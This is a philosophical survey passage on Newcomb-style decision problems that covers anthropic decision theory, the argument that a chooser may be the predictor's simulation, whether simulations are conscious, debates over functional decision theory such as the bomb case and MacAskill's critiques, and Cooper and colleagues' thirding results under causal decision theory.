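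Selfishness can lead to either price. Armstrong imagines two otherwise identical agents, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Both exist after tails, but only one, equally likely to be either, exists after heads. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about her own body, so she doesn't care what Snow White pays in a world where Beauty doesn't exist. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about whichever of them exists after heads, since that person has her psychology, but after tails she cares only about herself.

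| What Beauty cares about | Value of buying at price x | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| A cause shared by all the copies | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 |
| The total well-being of the copies | 1 − 3x/2 | £2/3 |
| The average well-being of the copies | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |
| Herself, physically | 1/2 − 3x/4 | £2/3 |
| Herself, psychologically | 1/2 − x | £1/2 |

Armstrong concludes that selfishness "is not a stable concept", and that agents who could change their definition of it would have a motive to do so. This is a problem for anyone who rejects the simulation argument simply because a simulation would be selfish.

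Armstrong also needs to explain why Beauty may take her copies' decisions into account when she doesn't cause them. He defines a linking between two agents as a restriction on the pairs of decisions they could reach, such as "we will both decide the same way". A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. Identical agents who believe they will decide alike do so, but they also decide alike if they believe they will decide differently, so only the first linking is self-confirming. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility given the linking, using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds. Armstrong describes the theory as the version of updateless decision theory for problems of self-location.

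Preferences affect which decisions are linked. If one copy is selfish and the other altruistic, they may decide differently even if both believe they will decide alike, so the altruist can't count on the other to do as she does. But the decisions of two selfish copies can be linked even though the copies want different things, because they reason in the same words from the same information. To get a recommendation for them, Armstrong adds the principle that agents should decide alike in any two situations that offer the same possible linked decisions and the same utilities. He concedes that a causal decision theorist could object that this brings in evidential decision theory, and answers that selfish agents can think of the principle as a deal that benefits all of them.

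Applying the linking to Newcomb's problem gives a selfish chooser a reason to one-box after all. Suppose again that you are equally likely to be the original or the simulation. If you are the original, one-boxing gets you $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, because your simulation one-boxed too. If you are the simulation, you get nothing either way. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore 1/2 × $999,000 = $499,500, or $499,000 if the simulation can enjoy a simulated $1,000 from two-boxing. EDT gives the same result for a perfect predictor, and Neal notes that it recommends one-boxing even to someone who wouldn't care about the original. So the premise about the original's earnings is needed only if you treat the other's choice as fixed.

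The definition of a linking doesn't mention experience, but experience can affect the price of the coupon. Armstrong has a machine offer the bet and specifies that it is not conscious, since otherwise a thoroughgoing altruist would have to care about its losses too. We can extend his example by supposing that after tails the researchers create one conscious Beauty and one zombie, who answer every offer alike. If they both give their winnings to a cause, the price remains £2/3, because the zombie's winnings help the cause as much as Beauty's do. If Beauty cares about total well-being, and well-being requires experience, the zombie's winnings benefit nobody. The value of buying then falls to 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x, so she should pay at most £1/2, even though the zombie still decides exactly as she does.

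### An automaton that wants puppies

A being without experience can bet for a cause only if it can have a goal beyond itself. Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox*, an essay from a research programme in physics, is a good test because its contestant is an automaton, programmed to obtain as many puppies as possible. The automaton can open only box A or both A and B. Box B always contains one puppy. Box A contains three if the predictor expects the automaton to open only A, and one if she expects it to open both. So the automaton gets three puppies if it opens only A and two if it opens both, even though opening B always adds one.

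The predictor fills the boxes after running a perfect simulation of the automaton. In the essay's solution, the automaton and its simulation have the same algorithm and inputs, and neither can know which of them it is. The simulation must allow that the boxes may still be empty, in which case its choice will determine how the predictor fills them. It therefore opens only box A, to maximise the number of puppies the real automaton gets. The real automaton reasons the same way and gets three puppies.

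If the simulation opens only box A, the real automaton gets two more puppies. If the real automaton opens only box A, it gets one fewer. With equal credence in being either machine, opening only A is therefore better by an expected half a puppy. But if each machine counted only the puppies it obtained itself, opening both boxes would be better by the same amount. The essay begins with an automaton that tries to obtain puppies and ends with a simulation that tries to obtain them for the real automaton, without explaining the change.

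A programmer could make the change without giving the machine any experience. If the instruction is "maximise the puppies you obtain", "you" in the simulation could refer to the simulation or to the machine the programmer had in mind. The programmer can remove the ambiguity by replacing "you" with the real automaton's serial number. The simulation would then contain the same serial number and choose for the automaton that bears it. Similarly, a thermostat in a hallway can control the temperature of a bedroom without having to feel the cold in either place.

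If wanting requires experience, the thermostat doesn't want the bedroom to be warm, and the automaton doesn't want puppies. But the predictor only needs the simulation's procedure to select the act that would produce more puppies for the automaton, and a procedure can do that whether or not it counts as wanting anything.

The automaton doesn't need experience to be ignorant of which machine it is, either. The essay's claim that neither machine can know which one it is amounts to saying that they have the same program and the same inputs. That is enough for a programmer who has to write one rule for both machines. It isn't clearly enough for you, since your own experience may be evidence that you aren't a simulation of this kind.

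### Whether a non-conscious simulation has interests

The argument that you may be the simulation assumes both that you could be it and that it would choose for the original's benefit. These assumptions seem to fit different kinds of simulation. You could be a conscious simulation, but it may have interests of its own. For instance, it might care more about how it spends its remaining time than about somebody else's million. If nothing can be good or bad for a being without experience, a non-conscious simulation has no welfare to compete with the original's, but it seems that you couldn't be one.

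For a conscious simulation, the conflict is less serious than it looks, because you can have interests of your own and still care about the original's. Suppose you count everybody's welfare equally, and the simulation enjoys a simulated $1,000 as much as the original would enjoy a real one. If you are the simulation, one-boxing brings the original $1,000,000 and costs you $1,000. If you think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the original, CDT still favours one-boxing, by $499,000 instead of $499,500. The simulated prize would have to be worth $999,000 to the simulation before the two acts were equally good.

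It is also unclear whether an exact conscious simulation has a welfare separate from the original's, at least until it chooses. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Dai imagines that you and everyone else live in a simulation that runs in 100 identical, synchronised copies. You can keep one copy for certain, or take a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. Both options leave one copy on average, but Dai would choose the certain option. Intuitively, he thinks extra identical copies of him add little value as long as one survives. He recognises that this conflicts with versions of utilitarianism that count every individual in full, and he doesn't know whether an egoist who cares only about pleasure should think a second copy doubles the pleasure.

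Bostrom takes the opposite view in a passage that one of Dai's readers quotes. He finds it implausible that torturing somebody would be any less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. Even if Dai's intuition is right, it would be of limited help with Newcomb's problem. The original and the simulation may have the same experiences while they deliberate, but afterwards the original collects the money and the simulation ends, so their interests could diverge when the payoff matters.

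A non-conscious simulation doesn't necessarily choose for the original's benefit just because it has no welfare of its own. If the original is selfish, a functionally exact zombie is selfish too, in whatever sense a zombie can have aims. It would say "everything to me!" just as she would, and choose accordingly. A coarser simulation might not share her aims. To predict her correctly, it only has to return the same choice, and in principle it could do that while pursuing the opposite goal and always making the wrong choice for that goal. We therefore can't infer from the predictor's accuracy whose payoff the simulation is choosing for.

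The zombie's lack of welfare doesn't rescue the argument that you may be the zombie. If you are certain that you aren't, CDT gives no weight to what you would want if you were, so it doesn't matter how strongly the zombie favors the original's interests.

One reply is that a utility function can assign value to copies of your decision procedure on any basis. It can value every copy equally, only those that run on living brains, or none. An agent that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips in the world doesn't care what happens to any copy of itself, and it doesn't need to ask whether a copy is conscious before deciding what the copy should do. People ask because most of us think experience matters morally, but on this view that is a fact about our values, not a rule of decision theory.

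The reply is right that you and the simulation can both value the original's money, and so have the same goal, whether or not the simulation feels anything. But a shared goal is not a reason to think that you might be the simulation. You and your accountant may both want you to pay less tax, but that doesn't make you unsure which of you is which. Shared computation, rather than a shared goal, connects the paperclip maximiser's choice to its copy's.

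If you choose the output of a computation that you and the simulation share, it doesn't matter whether the simulation cares about you. If you are selfish and the simulation is an exact zombie copy of you, you one-box because you want $1,000,000 for yourself. The zombie wrongly represents itself as you, so it also one-boxes to get the money. It will never receive the money, but the predictor still fills your box.

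## Which physical processes carry out your decision procedure, 2017 to 2019

An exact zombie copy of you plausibly carries out your decision procedure, since it matches you step for step. It is less clear what would make a predictor's process a run of your procedure if she used pencil and paper, or a machine built nothing like a brain. Functional decision theory, introduced in 2017, assumes that this question has an answer. Its critics doubted that it does, and they also objected to the theory's recommendations.

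### Two calculators and one function

Functional decision theory (FDT) grew out of timeless and updateless decision theory. Under all three, you choose the output of your decision procedure. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) treats that procedure as a fixed mathematical function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, defends FDT.

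The theory needs a test for what else would change if the function returned something different. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. Their example, like Yudkowsky's earlier one, is a pair of calculators, here working out 6288 + 1048 = 7336. The two may differ in design and origin, so humans could have built one and aliens the other. But if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if somebody had bought a green one in Paris.

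The same relation can hold between you and a machine. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 defence of FDT, points out that if you predict that a calculator will answer 76 to 34 + 42, your prediction and the calculator's answer both depend on addition. You can make this prediction without knowing how the calculator is wired.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the test to the predictor. She might use a mental model of you, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. They hold that in each case her prediction depends on your decision function to the extent that she represents you accurately. The test has no condition about experience, and they take no position on what computations ultimately are.

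### Finding yourself in a description of the world

Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Naturalized induction* that CDT and EDT also face the question of what counts as running your procedure, even though they evaluate your physical acts. To work out which possible worlds fit its observations, an agent that is part of the physical world must find what in each world, if anything, counts as itself making those observations. A world that contains only rocks is easy to rule out. Harder cases need a general rule for identifying observers in a physical description, which the writer Rob Bensinger calls a phenomenological bridge.

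Oesterheld shows how much can depend on this rule with a case called One Button Per Agent. Two similar agents want the same thing, and each has a button. Pressing agent 1's button creates 1 unit of value, while pressing agent 2's destroys 50. You know that agent 1 is an instance of you, but you must decide whether to also count agent 2 as someone you might be.

- If you should, and you think you are equally likely to be either, CDT values pressing at 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 50 = −24.5.
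- If you shouldn't, you must be agent 1, and CDT values pressing at +1.

This is Newcomb's problem with different prizes. Pressing corresponds to two-boxing, and agent 2 to the simulation. On either view, EDT recommends not pressing, provided the agents' choices are strongly correlated.

In a second case, the same problem arises for EDT as well. The two agents live in different, equally likely possible worlds, only one of which is real. If you might be the agent in world 2, both theories tell you not to press the button. If that agent doesn't count as you, you can infer from your own existence that world 2 isn't real, so you can safely press it. If the agent in world 2 is a zombie, someone who thinks she could only be a conscious being presses the button, while someone who thinks she could be anything with her functional organisation does not.

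Oesterheld doubts that anyone can supply the missing rule, because he suspects there is no objective truth about which algorithm a physical process carries out. One proposal he considers is that a process carries out an algorithm to the extent that their outputs match. But merge sort and insertion sort, two standard methods of sorting a list, always give the same result by different steps. If experience depends on the steps, you can't tell from matching outputs which process you could be.

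Oesterheld thinks theories in which you choose a computation's output avoid the problem. In his own version, the agent pretends to be one of Fallenstein's l-zombies, a computation that nobody runs. It asks what its output would indicate about the real world, and never has to locate itself there. It doesn't press the button in either case. Oesterheld treats the l-zombie as a useful fiction, not as something the agent might really be. A causal decision theorist can't use this fiction unless she stretches "cause" to include what a computation's output determines. An l-zombie has no physical effects, so every act would otherwise seem equally good to her.

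An agent that pretends not to exist can't use its existence as evidence, so it refuses the button even when world 2 plainly contains no copy of it. This approach works by counting every correlation between the agent's output and the world, but Yudkowsky and Soares want to ignore some, such as those involving the colours of the two calculators. They therefore still have to say which processes compute the agent's function.

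### Whether there is a fact about which function a process computes

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and none whenever ours does. It might work out the sum and then reverse the sign. Or people in that country might write negative numbers without a sign and positive ones with it, in which case it computes exactly what ours does. MacAskill holds that there are only two physical processes, and that whether they carry out the same algorithm is a matter of interpretation. If so, whether the predictor's simulation runs your algorithm is also a matter of interpretation, and FDT tells you to one-box on one interpretation and to two-box on another.

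One commenter answered that you and a simulation that outputs "deux boîtes" are still linked in the way that matters. That seems right for this example.

If our calculator displays 7336, you can expect the foreign one to display −7336, whatever anybody takes the minus sign to mean. Similarly, the predictor follows a rule for filling the box or leaving it empty based on the simulation's output, so you can infer from your choice whether the box is full.

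MacAskill raises a harder case, in which part of the US economy might run your decision procedure. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs an algorithm if its states map onto the algorithm's steps, and a great many mappings are available. If part of the economy did run your procedure, then imagining a different output would mean imagining a different economy too. You could exclude mappings that can be constructed only after seeing how the economy behaved, since they wouldn't help you predict anything, but this proposal is not a worked-out theory. Abram Demski, who defends FDT and related theories, agrees in his replies to MacAskill that a successful account must avoid this result, and calls this problem one of the main obstacles to finding one.

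Demski also replies that he needs facts about computation anyway, because he thinks whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations occur in it. Neal's version of the argument that you may be the simulation relies on functionalism, so if there is no fact about which functions a machine carries out, there may also be no fact about whether the simulation is conscious. The indeterminacy objection therefore threatens both arguments for one-boxing. It spares only people who tie experience to living tissue, and they had already ruled out being a computer simulation.

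MacAskill also objects that most predictors wouldn't run your algorithm. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. FDT then recommends two-boxing, which he thinks removes much of FDT's appeal, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Several commenters accepted two-boxing in this case, because the predictor will have filled a Scot's opaque box even if she takes both boxes.

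He also imagines making a crude physical cause gradually more like a predictor. At some point, a tiny change would switch FDT's advice. Demski answers that every theory's advice switches suddenly when one option overtakes another. If you are unsure whether a process shares your computation, the value of one-boxing rises smoothly with your confidence that it does, even though your decision changes suddenly.

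### Acts that are bad for the person who acts

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) says he recommended major revisions when he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, partly because it gives no method for supposing that a mathematical function returns something it doesn't. When mathematicians suppose a falsehood to refute it, they accept everything that follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

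Schwarz asks why you shouldn't suppose instead that you are the kind of person who one-boxes. That supposition is possible, and it seems to be enough for Newcomb's problem, because if you had been such a person when the predictor scanned you, her simulation would have one-boxed. You wouldn't need to settle which function the simulation computes, or whether it feels anything.

Schwarz's main objection is that FDT gives people terrible advice. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Under FDT, you should refuse, because a reliable blackmailer would probably have left a refuser alone. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer one of your options.

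In another of his cases, you know that having children would make you miserable, but your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children, although nothing you do now could change the fact that you exist. Your father is conscious, but you know you are not him. Under FDT, you still choose as though you were deciding for both of you.

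### The bomb in the left box

MacAskill's best-known case has the same structure, with a simulation in the father's place. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you to find out which you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and put nothing there if she predicted Left. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation.

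Under CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100. Under FDT, you should take Left, because if your function returned "Left", the simulation would have too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill objects that you can see the bomb. He proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, that when you are certain what each act will bring, you should choose the one that brings you the most.

FDT's policy does very well when judged in advance. Suppose burning to death is as bad for you as losing $10 million. If you would take Left even after seeing a bomb there, you will find one only if the predictor errs, so your expected loss is $10,000,000 ÷ 10²⁴, or $10⁻¹⁷. If you would take Right, your expected loss is about $100. Taking Right is the better policy only if burning is worse than losing $10²⁶.

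Demski concludes that someone who complains on finding the bomb is like a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. He adds that a decision problem should include how people come to face it, and that we should judge a choice by its results across all the ways things could have gone.

Commenters also pointed out that Guaranteed Payoffs gives bad results in Parfit's hitchhiker, a case in which a driver finds you dying in the desert and will rescue you only if she predicts that you will pay her $1,000 once you reach the city. Once there, you are certain to be better off not paying, but people who reason that way die in the desert. This is a good reason to doubt the principle, though the hitchhiker who pays is alive because of their disposition to pay, while the person who takes Left and burns has gained nothing from being disposed to take Left.

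### Whether you might be the simulation

One commenter defended taking Left without appealing to a shared function. He argued that if the predictor simulated you reading the note, you are almost certainly the simulation, so you should take Left so the original doesn't have to pay the $100.

This defence requires the simulation to see what you see, but MacAskill doesn't specify that it does. Another commenter worked through both possibilities. If the simulation saw no bomb, it took Left, as anyone would. You do see a bomb, so you aren't the simulation, and the predictor must have made her one mistake, so you should take Right. Updateless decision theory also recommends Right in this case, because the prediction didn't depend on how your procedure responds to the input you now have. The dilemma arises only if the simulation also saw a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment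 theory"*, a 2026 essay, removes the ambiguity by specifying that the predictor predicts what you would do on seeing the bomb.

Suppose, then, that the simulation saw the bomb and the note, that it was conscious, and that you want the original to do well. Even so, the commenter's claim that you are almost certainly the simulation is true only of some people. It depends on what you were going to do:

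- If you are someone who takes Right, the simulation took Right and the original now faces a real bomb. Both of them read the note, so you are equally likely to be either. Taking Left saves the original $100 if you are the simulation and kills you if you are the original. With burning valued at $10 million, Right is better by nearly $5 million.
- If you are someone who takes Left, the original sees a bomb only after a mistake. You are then almost certain to be the simulation, and Left is better by nearly $100.

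CDT therefore endorses whichever act you already expected to choose. A thirder would need to have been about 99.999% sure of taking Left before reading the note. The defence can reassure someone who has already settled on Left, but it gives someone inclined to take Right no reason to change her mind.

If you are certain that you are conscious and that the simulation was not, the defence fails, because you must be the original and the bomb is real.

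Doubt about the simulation's consciousness has a much stranger effect. Suppose you are committed to taking Left and are 90% sure that no computer has experiences. If you are right, a conscious being reads this note only once in a trillion trillion cases, but if you are wrong, a conscious simulation reads it every time. A thirder should put the odds of being a conscious simulation at about 10²³ to 1, and a halfer should put them at about half that. It is hard to believe that reading a note about a bomb could settle whether computers can be conscious. The odds are so extreme because the case stipulates such a tiny error rate, and as one commenter observed, it is more likely that someone has misinformed you about the predictor.

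The defence also assumes that you care about the original. A purely selfish person should take Right, although before seeing the boxes she would have wanted to commit to taking Left.

### Taking Left because the output is shared

The defence from shared computation doesn't ask which of the two you are. It doesn't matter whether the simulation felt afraid, or whether there was a simulation at all, as long as the predictor worked out what your procedure returns on seeing the bomb and the note. The two defences compare as follows:

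| How the predictor worked out your choice | If you might be the simulation | If you set a shared output |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious simulation that saw the bomb | Left if you were already almost sure to take it, otherwise Right | Left |
| Non-conscious simulation that saw the bomb | Right | Left |
| Proof of what you would do on seeing the bomb | Right | Left |
| Simulation that saw no bomb | Right | Right |

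The simulation's lack of experience doesn't change FDT's advice, but makes it harder to accept. If the simulation is conscious, nearly every conscious being who reads the note and takes Left is a simulation whose choice saves the original person $100. If it isn't conscious, every conscious being who reads the note and takes Left burns to death, while the people who benefit from the policy find an empty box and never face the choice. As in Fallenstein's case for choosing B, the policy is best in advance, but anyone who consciously carries it out has reason to regret it.

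A defender of FDT might say that you could be merely hypothetical, a version of you that the predictor considered but that never existed. A reader similarly argued to Schwarz that if you refuse to pay a blackmailer, you are very likely a counterfactual version of yourself. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. That seems correct, and it is compatible with FDT, which requires only that the predictor's action depended on what your procedure returns. Schwarz accepts that people who refuse may face blackmail less often, but he doesn't think this bears on what you should do once you are facing it.

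### A list of conscious beings

The two defences have different implications for a zombie, so it matters whether applying a decision theory requires knowing which beings are conscious. Demski and Chris Leong debated this on LessWrong in 2019, under the heading *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics?* They asked whether a theory of what would happen if your procedure returned a different output would also show which beings you might be.

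Demski was drawn to the idea that all equally accurate predictors of you are equally instances of you, and equally conscious, whether they simulate your brain or reason about what you would do. Leong objected that a predictor might foresee your choice perfectly from high-level facts about you without creating any experience. He said that when you imagine choosing differently, you also have to imagine changes in everything that depends on your choice, but it doesn't follow that you could be any of those things.

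Leong preferred a theory that takes a list of conscious beings as an input and works with any list. If you changed your mind about consciousness, you would replace the list and keep the theory. Demski regarded this as a serious mark against a decision theory. He compared it to writing software that has to call someone else's "consciousness" library, when he couldn't see how the call would fit with the rest of the code. He also thought a decision theory should ignore inessential details, such as whether a table is made of wood or metal, and he counted the difference between carbon and silicon as one of them. Leong replied that Demski had himself built in a theory of consciousness, which Leong called naive functionalism.

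Leong also pointed out that the predictor could run one simulation and use it to predict any number of identical people. You might expect this to weaken the argument that you may be the simulation, since you would probably be one of the others. Demski answered that even a small chance of being the simulation is enough, citing a theorem by Jessica Taylor. The arithmetic of Newcomb's problem shows why. Suppose one conscious simulation decides whether to fill the boxes of N people, and you care about all of them equally. Your credence in being the simulation is only 1/(N + 1), but its choice is worth N × $1,000,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

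N/(N + 1) × ($1,000,000 − $1,000)

This is $499,500 for one person and approaches $999,000, the figure for a shared output, as N grows.

The exchange ended without agreement, but the disagreement mattered less than it first seemed. Demski said he had been thinking about what counts as an instance of you, and wasn't sure what to say about consciousness itself. He also allowed that someone who wants to stay neutral can do decision theory purely in terms of what depends on their choice. If so, FDT doesn't need Leong's list. A causal decision theorist who one-boxes because she may be the simulation does need it, unless she treats every accurate prediction as a possible self, as Demski does.

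### A person as a longer calculation

Soares raised a different difficulty in 2022, in a written dialogue with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on the Effective Altruism Forum. Carlsmith had written about the apparently magical power to control the past by one-boxing. Soares replied that he, as a whole person, has no such power, because the predictor examined an algorithm for making simple decisions and he is "a longer calculation" than that.

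He illustrated this with a predictor who can't foresee what you would draw if she handed you a pen, but easily foresees that you will one-box. Her model contains only the part of you that compares the two options, not the person who feels the wind on his face and draws a particular picture. Soares compared this to two calculations. You check whether 7 divides 1,331 and bet on the result. Later, he tests whether 1,331 is prime, and checks division by 7 along the way. It would be odd to say that his longer calculation caused your bet.

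Carlsmith asked Soares whether he controlled what the algorithm returned, and Soares answered that the algorithm controls him. Carlsmith found this coherent but continued to identify with his whole self, and suspected that they were partly arguing about how to use the word "you". Soares's answer suggests that the decision-maker FDT describes is something smaller than a person. It doesn't support two-boxing, because the contents of the opaque box still depend on the algorithm and Soares still follows it.

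The argument that you may be the simulation can also fail even if you are a functionalist. A model that only compares two options may be too coarse to have experiences like yours. If so, you can rule out being the model, although you and it still share the part that chooses.

The size of that part depends on how you decide. Soares granted that someone still wavering over Newcomb's problem draws on much more of her personality and on whatever arguments she has just heard, and he was willing to treat her and her algorithm as nearly the same thing. The predictor even has to account for the wind on your face if you let it determine how many boxes you take, as with Aaronson's memories of summer camp.

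## Counting the prediction itself as a possible self, 2022 to 2024

Demski was drawn to the idea that anything that predicts you accurately is an instance of you. Cooper and colleagues work out what causal decision theory would recommend to someone who believed this. They suggest extending the argument that you may be the simulation to cases where the predictor simulates nobody. If only behavioural or functional properties matter to whether you identify with something, and you believe the prediction will match your act, perhaps you should treat the prediction as an exact copy of yourself.

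A functionally exact zombie meets both the behavioural and the functional standard, but a proof that you will one-box meets only the behavioural one, as does a rule about philosophy students that happens to predict your choice correctly. Under either standard, the probability that the simulation is conscious no longer matters. Even if you are certain that a perfect predictor's simulation is a zombie, you can have a credence of 1/2 that you are the simulation, and CDT then favours one-boxing by $499,500, the same margin as if the simulation were conscious.

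Cooper and colleagues offer the suggestion tentatively and say little to defend it. Most of their work is mathematical. They investigate whether some reasonable set of self-locating beliefs would make the ex ante optimal policy rational under CDT in Newcomb's problem and similar problems.

### A predictor who is right three times in four

Suppose the predictor is only 75% accurate. She fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if you one-box and 0.25 if you two-box:

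- One-boxing: 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000
- Two-boxing: 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000

So one-boxing is still the optimal policy ex ante. Cooper and colleagues describe how the predictor could reach this accuracy by simulation. She tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she simulates you and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. If it lands heads, she fills the box with probability 1/2 without simulating anyone. A one-boxer then finds the million with probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75.

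This has the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, with one chooser after heads and two after tails. A halfer gives tails a credence of 1/2 and splits it between the two choosers, so her credence in being the simulation is 1/4. A thirder gives 1/3 to each of the three positions. CDT favours one-boxing for both of them:

- Halfer: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250
- Thirder: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 = $332,667

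The thirder's figure has a useful property. Her credence in each position is proportional to the number of times she expects to occupy it. She expects half a simulation and one original, or 1.5 choosers in all, so we can also write her figure as

(0.5 × $1,000,000 − 1 × $1,000) ÷ 1.5

The part in brackets is $499,000, the difference between $750,000 and $251,000. Dividing by 1.5 doesn't change its sign, so in this game CDT with thirding recommends one-boxing whenever one-boxing is the better policy. The halfer's figure has no such connection to the value of the policy.

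EDT needs the opposite rule, so *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), a study of decision-makers who forget, pairs CDT with thirding and EDT with a form of halfing. EDT already credits your choice with what both choosers do after tails, so giving tails extra weight because it contains two choosers would count the same benefit twice. The table shows how large the opaque prize must be for each combination to favour one-boxing against the 75% predictor, if the transparent box still holds $1,000.

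| Way of deciding | Opaque prize must exceed |
|---|---|
| Best policy in advance | $2,000 |
| CDT with thirding | $2,000 |
| CDT with halfing | $3,000 |
| EDT with halfing | $2,000 |
| EDT with thirding | $1,500 |

If the opaque prize is $2,500, for example, one-boxers average $1,875 and two-boxers average $1,625. A causal decision theorist who is a halfer takes both boxes anyway, because one-boxing looks $125 worse to her.

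### What the theorem promises

Piccione and Rubinstein proved the general result in 1997. It applies when other parts of the world depend on your way of choosing only because they contain exact copies of you. In that case, every ex ante optimal policy is compatible with CDT plus thirding, meaning that if you expect to follow the policy everywhere else, no act looks better to you here than the acts the policy prescribes.

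Oesterheld and Conitzer built on this in a 2022 paper, *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?* ("De se" is philosophers' term for self-locating.) As Cooper and colleagues restate the paper's theorem, a policy is compatible with CDT plus thirding if and only if no slight shift towards any act would raise its ex ante value. The best policy always meets this condition, because otherwise a slight shift would improve it.

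Bad policies can pass it too. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, the police have caught Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora robbing a bank. Each can cooperate by refusing to testify against the other, or defect. Theodora will face the decision twice, with no memory of the first time, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoffs are:

| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
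|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, then on each occasion Theodora will cooperate with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Nobody in this story runs a simulation, but F(p) is also the probability you would get if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea on each occasion and copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6. So Dorothea can reason as if there were six simulations and one original, and thirding then gives her a credence of 6/7 in being a simulation.

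Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19 to her. This policy is compatible with CDT, as the theorem implies, but so are two others. Always defecting is worth 2.08, and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 is worth only 1.68, the least of any policy. The worst policy is compatible with CDT because a slight shift in either direction from the minimum makes almost no difference to its value. Dorothea can therefore follow CDT without arriving at the best policy. The 75% predictor is a simpler case, because every shift towards one-boxing improves the policy, and only one-boxing with certainty is compatible with CDT.

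Neal considers a predictor whose simulations are somewhat unreliable, so she runs several and takes the majority vote to improve her accuracy. He finds that you may do best by choosing at random whether to take one box or two.

### Weights in place of simulations

Dorothea could pretend that Theodora was running simulations because F(p) was a suitable polynomial. Other kinds of dependence can't be treated as simulations in this way. In another version of the example, Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, and Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability √(0.8p + 0.1), a square root that no fixed number of simulations can produce exactly.

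Cooper and colleagues' most general method drops the simulations. They call it Generalised Generalised Thirding (GGT), because it extends a version of thirding that already had the name Generalised Thirding. It assigns each process that depends on your policy a weight, which reflects how fast the process's behaviour changes when your policy does. Let π be your policy and F(π) the behaviour of the process. If you shift your policy a small fraction ε of the way towards some act, the weight ρ and a "transformation" τ must satisfy

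new behaviour = F(π) + ε × ρ × (τ − F(π))

to a close approximation. Here τ is the behaviour that your act turns into if you are the process. So the process moves towards τ at ρ times the rate at which you move towards the act. Your credence in being the process is its weight, multiplied by the number of times you expect it to act and divided by the same total for all the processes, yourself included. You then apply CDT as usual. If the process doesn't respond to your policy at all, you can give it no weight.

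If you one-box with probability p, the 75% predictor fills the box with probability 0.25 + 0.5p. This probability changes half as fast as p, so the natural weight for the prediction is 1/2, compared with 1 for you. Your credence in being the prediction is then (1/2) ÷ (1 + 1/2) = 1/3, the same as a thirder's credence in the coin-tossing version. CDT again favours one-boxing by $332,667.

This calculation is a shortcut. Cooper and colleagues apply GGT to the twins and not to this predictor, and their definition allows a weight of 1/2 here only if you are equally likely to take one box or two. Suppose instead that you are certain to one-box, so the box is full with probability 0.75. A shift towards two-boxing lowers that probability at a rate of 0.5. With a weight of 1/2, τ would have to satisfy 1/2 × (τ − 0.75) = −0.5, which makes it −0.25, and nothing can fill a box with a negative probability.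 The smallest weight that avoids this is 2/3, which makes τ zero. Any larger weight will also do:

| Weight of the prediction | Credence in being it | Chance of a full box if you are it and one-box | Chance if you are it and two-box | CDT favours one-boxing by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/5 | 75% | 0% | $299,400 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 75% | 25% | $249,500 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 75% | 50% | $166,333 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 75% | 70% | $45,364 |

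As the weight grows, you become more confident that you are the prediction, but your act has less effect if you are. These changes offset each other. If you multiply the last column by 1 plus the weight, you get $499,000 in every row, which is the gain from one-boxing as a policy. More generally, Cooper and colleagues prove that if the dependence is smooth enough, every ex ante optimal policy is compatible with CDT plus GGT, whichever of the infinitely many permitted sets of weights you use.

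### Where the method fails

"Smooth enough" means differentiable, so that the rate of change exists. Continuity is enough for a weaker result. Dorothea replaces the real dependence with a series of better approximations, each involving more simulations, and some of the policies that CDT approves under these approximations approach the best one.

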